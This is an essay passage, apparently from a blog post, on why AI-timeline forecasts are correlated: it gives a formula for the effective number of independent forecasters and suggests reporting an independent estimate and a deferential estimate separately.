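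Goldman makes this point about followers who repeat whatever a guru says. Most forecasters are somewhere between followers and independent observers, because they read the same graphs and talk to the same people. If the errors of n equally good forecasters have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is worth about as much as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 forecasters are worth about nine. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth about two, and adding another thousand would hardly help.

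METR's assessment shows how this can happen without anyone doing anything wrong. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi describes how the AI Futures Project, Christiano, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and others revised their timelines after it appeared. To a large extent they were responding to the same data from one company, and they couldn't see most of it. Someone who read all the revisions might mistake them for separate reasons to expect AI sooner. The forecasters did still add some judgement of their own. For instance, the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody slows development by much, while thezvi puts the chance below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

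Mistakes can then spread into decisions. One advocate of research on enhancing human intelligence reported asking more than five funders about it, and said all of them had dismissed it because AI timelines were short. Their agreement would be evidence for short timelines if each had examined the question, but much weaker evidence if they had all relied on the same few forecasters. A single error by those forecasters could then have put off all of these funders.

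Some people therefore argue that forecasters should publish what they believe on their own reasoning, even when they expect that deferring to others would be more accurate. A forecaster could also give two numbers, such as a 30% chance of AGI by 2035 from their own analysis and 45% after considering other people's views. Anyone combining many forecasts should use the first number, and someone who only wants this forecaster's best guess should use the second.
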